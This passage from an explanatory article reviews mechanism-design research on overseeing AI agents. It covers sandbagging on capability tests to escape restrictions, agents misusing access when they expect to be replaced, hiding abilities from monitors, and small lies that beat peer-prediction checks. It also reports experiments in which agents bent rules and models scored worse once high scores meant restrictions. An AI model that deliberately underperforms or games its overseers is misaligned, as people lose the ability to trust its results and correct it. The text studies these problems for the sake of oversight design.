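| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The penalty cancelled the reward for a correct verdict, so accepting work could never earn a higher reward than rejecting it. But without an explanation, the penalty had no significant effect on any model. An audit message that named the violation was clearly effective in only one model.

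These agents had only four rounds to react, and they were bending a rule that nobody could follow, which is more excusable than rigging a market. When Cahyono let them send complete records, they rejected deliberately faulty work in 133 of 135 cases. It therefore seems sensible for an authority to explain its fines and, before raising them, to check whether the rule itself is causing the problem.

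### Abilities that an AI can hide but not fake

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people with private information will do what the designer wants. Auction rules are a common example. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose aims and abilities their overseer does not know.

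Their theory relies on an asymmetry in testing. A system can pass a test of writing malicious code only if it has that skill, but a system with the skill can also fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A low score therefore does not prove that the system lacks the skill.

In the simplest version of the model, the right action θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. For example, θ might be the share of a repair budget that a job needs. The AI system knows θ, but the overseer does not. If the system takes action a, the overseer's loss is (a − θ)², so large errors matter much more than small ones. The system's own target is θ + b, where b is its bias.

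If the overseer knows the bias but can only cap the system's spending, the best cap for a bias of 0.25 is 0.75. The system hits this cap whenever θ is above 0.5, and the right answers in those cases average 0.75. For any bias b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b, so a more biased system should get a lower cap.

The overseer may instead know only a test score, in which case the outcome depends on which systems are more biased. Suppose the weaker of two systems can spend at most 0.6 and has a bias of 0.4, while the stronger can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The best caps are 0.6 for the weaker system and 0.9 for the stronger. The stronger system has no reason to fail the test, because passing gives it a higher cap, and the weaker one cannot pass. The score therefore reveals each system's bias, and the overseer does as well as if it had known everything.

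Now suppose the stronger system is the more biased. The weaker can spend up to 0.9 and has a bias of 0.1, and the stronger has a bias of 0.4. The overseer would like to cap the weaker at 0.9 and the stronger at 0.6, but the stronger would fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. This makes the test useless, so the overseer's best option is a single cap for both. If the two systems are equally common, that cap is about 0.71, which is too tight for the weaker system and too loose for the stronger.

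The second case is uncomfortably close to current practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards for models that show dangerous abilities in tests, so a model trying to avoid restrictions has a reason to score badly. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. The result is also less useful than it looks for deciding which of the two cases applies, because it assumes that the overseer already knows how bias varies with ability.

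### Permission, limits and rewards compared

Bergemann and colleagues also consider using a weaker AI system as the overseer. It cannot do the task and does not know θ, but it can detect the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading that system's reasoning. They compare three powers a human might give this overseer.

With permission, the overseer can only let the stronger system act freely or refuse. If it refuses, the action is fixed at 0.5 and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With a range, the overseer limits which actions the system may choose. With rewards, the overseer can charge the system for each unit of spending. A charge of 2b per unit exactly offsets a bias of b, because the system then gains most by choosing a = θ.

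But the overseer may have its own bias and use its power to get what it wants. The table gives the human's average loss in the model.

| Overseer's power | Unbiased overseer, AI bias 0.3 | Overseer bias 0.1, unbiased AI | Overseer bias 0.1, AI bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0.083 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Range of actions | 0.054 | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An unbiased overseer does best with rewards. An overseer with a bias of 0.1 uses rewards to make even an unbiased system spend 0.1 too much, whereas with permission alone it would have let that system act correctly. Permission is the safest power to give this overseer when fewer than about 9 per cent of systems have a bias of 0.3. A range is best between about 9 and 12 per cent, and rewards are best above that.

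The figures for permission are optimistic because this overseer judges the system's bias perfectly and never approves anything by mistake, as people often do when they answer an agent's permission prompts.

### A menu that keeps the overseer honest

The paper's most ambitious result is a way to get the right action every time from two biased systems. The human writes a menu of reward schemes, one for each possible bias of the stronger system, and the overseer picks from it. Each scheme cancels the bias it is meant for. It also rewards two actions far outside the normal range, which the stronger system will take only if the overseer has picked the wrong scheme.

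Suppose the overseer has a bias of 0.1 and the stronger system a bias of 0.3. The overseer would like to report the system's bias as only 0.2, so that the system keeps spending 0.1 too much. But the system then jumps to the extreme action whenever θ is above 0.9. If that action is 1.6, the overseer loses about 0.030 on average by lying and 0.010 by telling the truth. So it tells the truth, and the stronger system chooses θ. The human only needs to know an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

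This scheme is ingenious, but it relies on strong assumptions. The overseer must measure the other system's bias exactly, and the human must be able to observe the action precisely and promise whatever reward the scheme requires. The system must also be able to take the extreme actions, so an innocent mistake can be harmful. If an honest overseer estimated the bias as 0.28 instead of 0.3, the system would take the extreme action in 2 per cent of cases, and the human's average loss would be about 0.008. That is almost as bad as letting the biased overseer set rewards as it liked. In a real system, the extreme action might be a ruinous payment or a deleted database, which few people would want to reward.

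The stronger system must also respond to rewards exactly as the theory predicts. Bergemann and colleagues say that an AI system's "preferences" may be just a compact description of consistent choices, and they do not claim that it has desires. They cite evidence that language models' choices have become more consistent as the models have grown, but accept that measured preferences can depend on the wording of the prompt. Cahyono's agents barely reacted to an unexplained penalty. Tran and Yu's models rarely tried a price war during training, so they never learned to wage one, even though it would have been profitable. Such systems might respond to a carefully calculated reward scheme in ways its designer did not expect.

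For groups of agents, the general theory usually guarantees only that good behaviour is one stable outcome. There may be others, and Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out collusion to later work. This matters for the AI sellers because firms with the same instructions can end up either competing or dividing the market.

### When today's behaviour affects tomorrow's permissions

The model describes a single round in which the system takes a test, receives its rules and acts. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to a continuing relationship, in which the system's aims and abilities may change and the overseer may see only the results of the system's actions. Tian also separates a system's abilities from its authority, because an overseer can cut off access to a tool even when the overseer cannot tell how well the system could use it.

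In this setting, future permissions can work as a reward. Suppose access to a company's accounts is worth 3 points a day to an agent, and misusing it once would bring 10 points. The overseer detects misuse a quarter of the time and then withdraws access permanently. With 20 days left, the agent risks losing 60 points, an expected loss of 15, which is more than it would gain from misuse. With 10 days left, the expected loss is only 7.5, which is less than the gain. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon has little to lose, so the overseer would need tighter limits or better monitoring towards the end.

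In Tian's model, better monitoring never hurts the overseer as long as it can ignore some of what it learns. Acting on everything can hurt, because if every sign of a new ability leads to tighter restrictions, the system has a reason to hide its abilities. The overseer may then learn more by promising not to use certain test results against the system.

Tian also finds a limit to using agents to check each other. Bergemann and colleagues show that if agents' private information is related, an overseer can make lying unprofitable by rewarding each agent according to how well its report predicts the others' reports. This works when the possible reports are clearly distinct. But if an agent can misstate its report by a tiny amount h, it may gain in proportion to h, while a standard scoring rule penalises it in proportion to h². If the gain is h and the penalty is 100h², the penalty for a lie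 of 0.1 is ten times the gain, but the gain from a lie of 0.001 is ten times the penalty. A harsher penalty makes the profitable lies smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

Neither Tian nor Bergemann and colleagues tested their schemes on real AI systems. Tian's overseer also commits in advance to how it will treat the system in every situation. A company that promised not to act on certain test results might well break that promise if a result was alarming, and a system that expected this would still have the same reason to hide its abilities.
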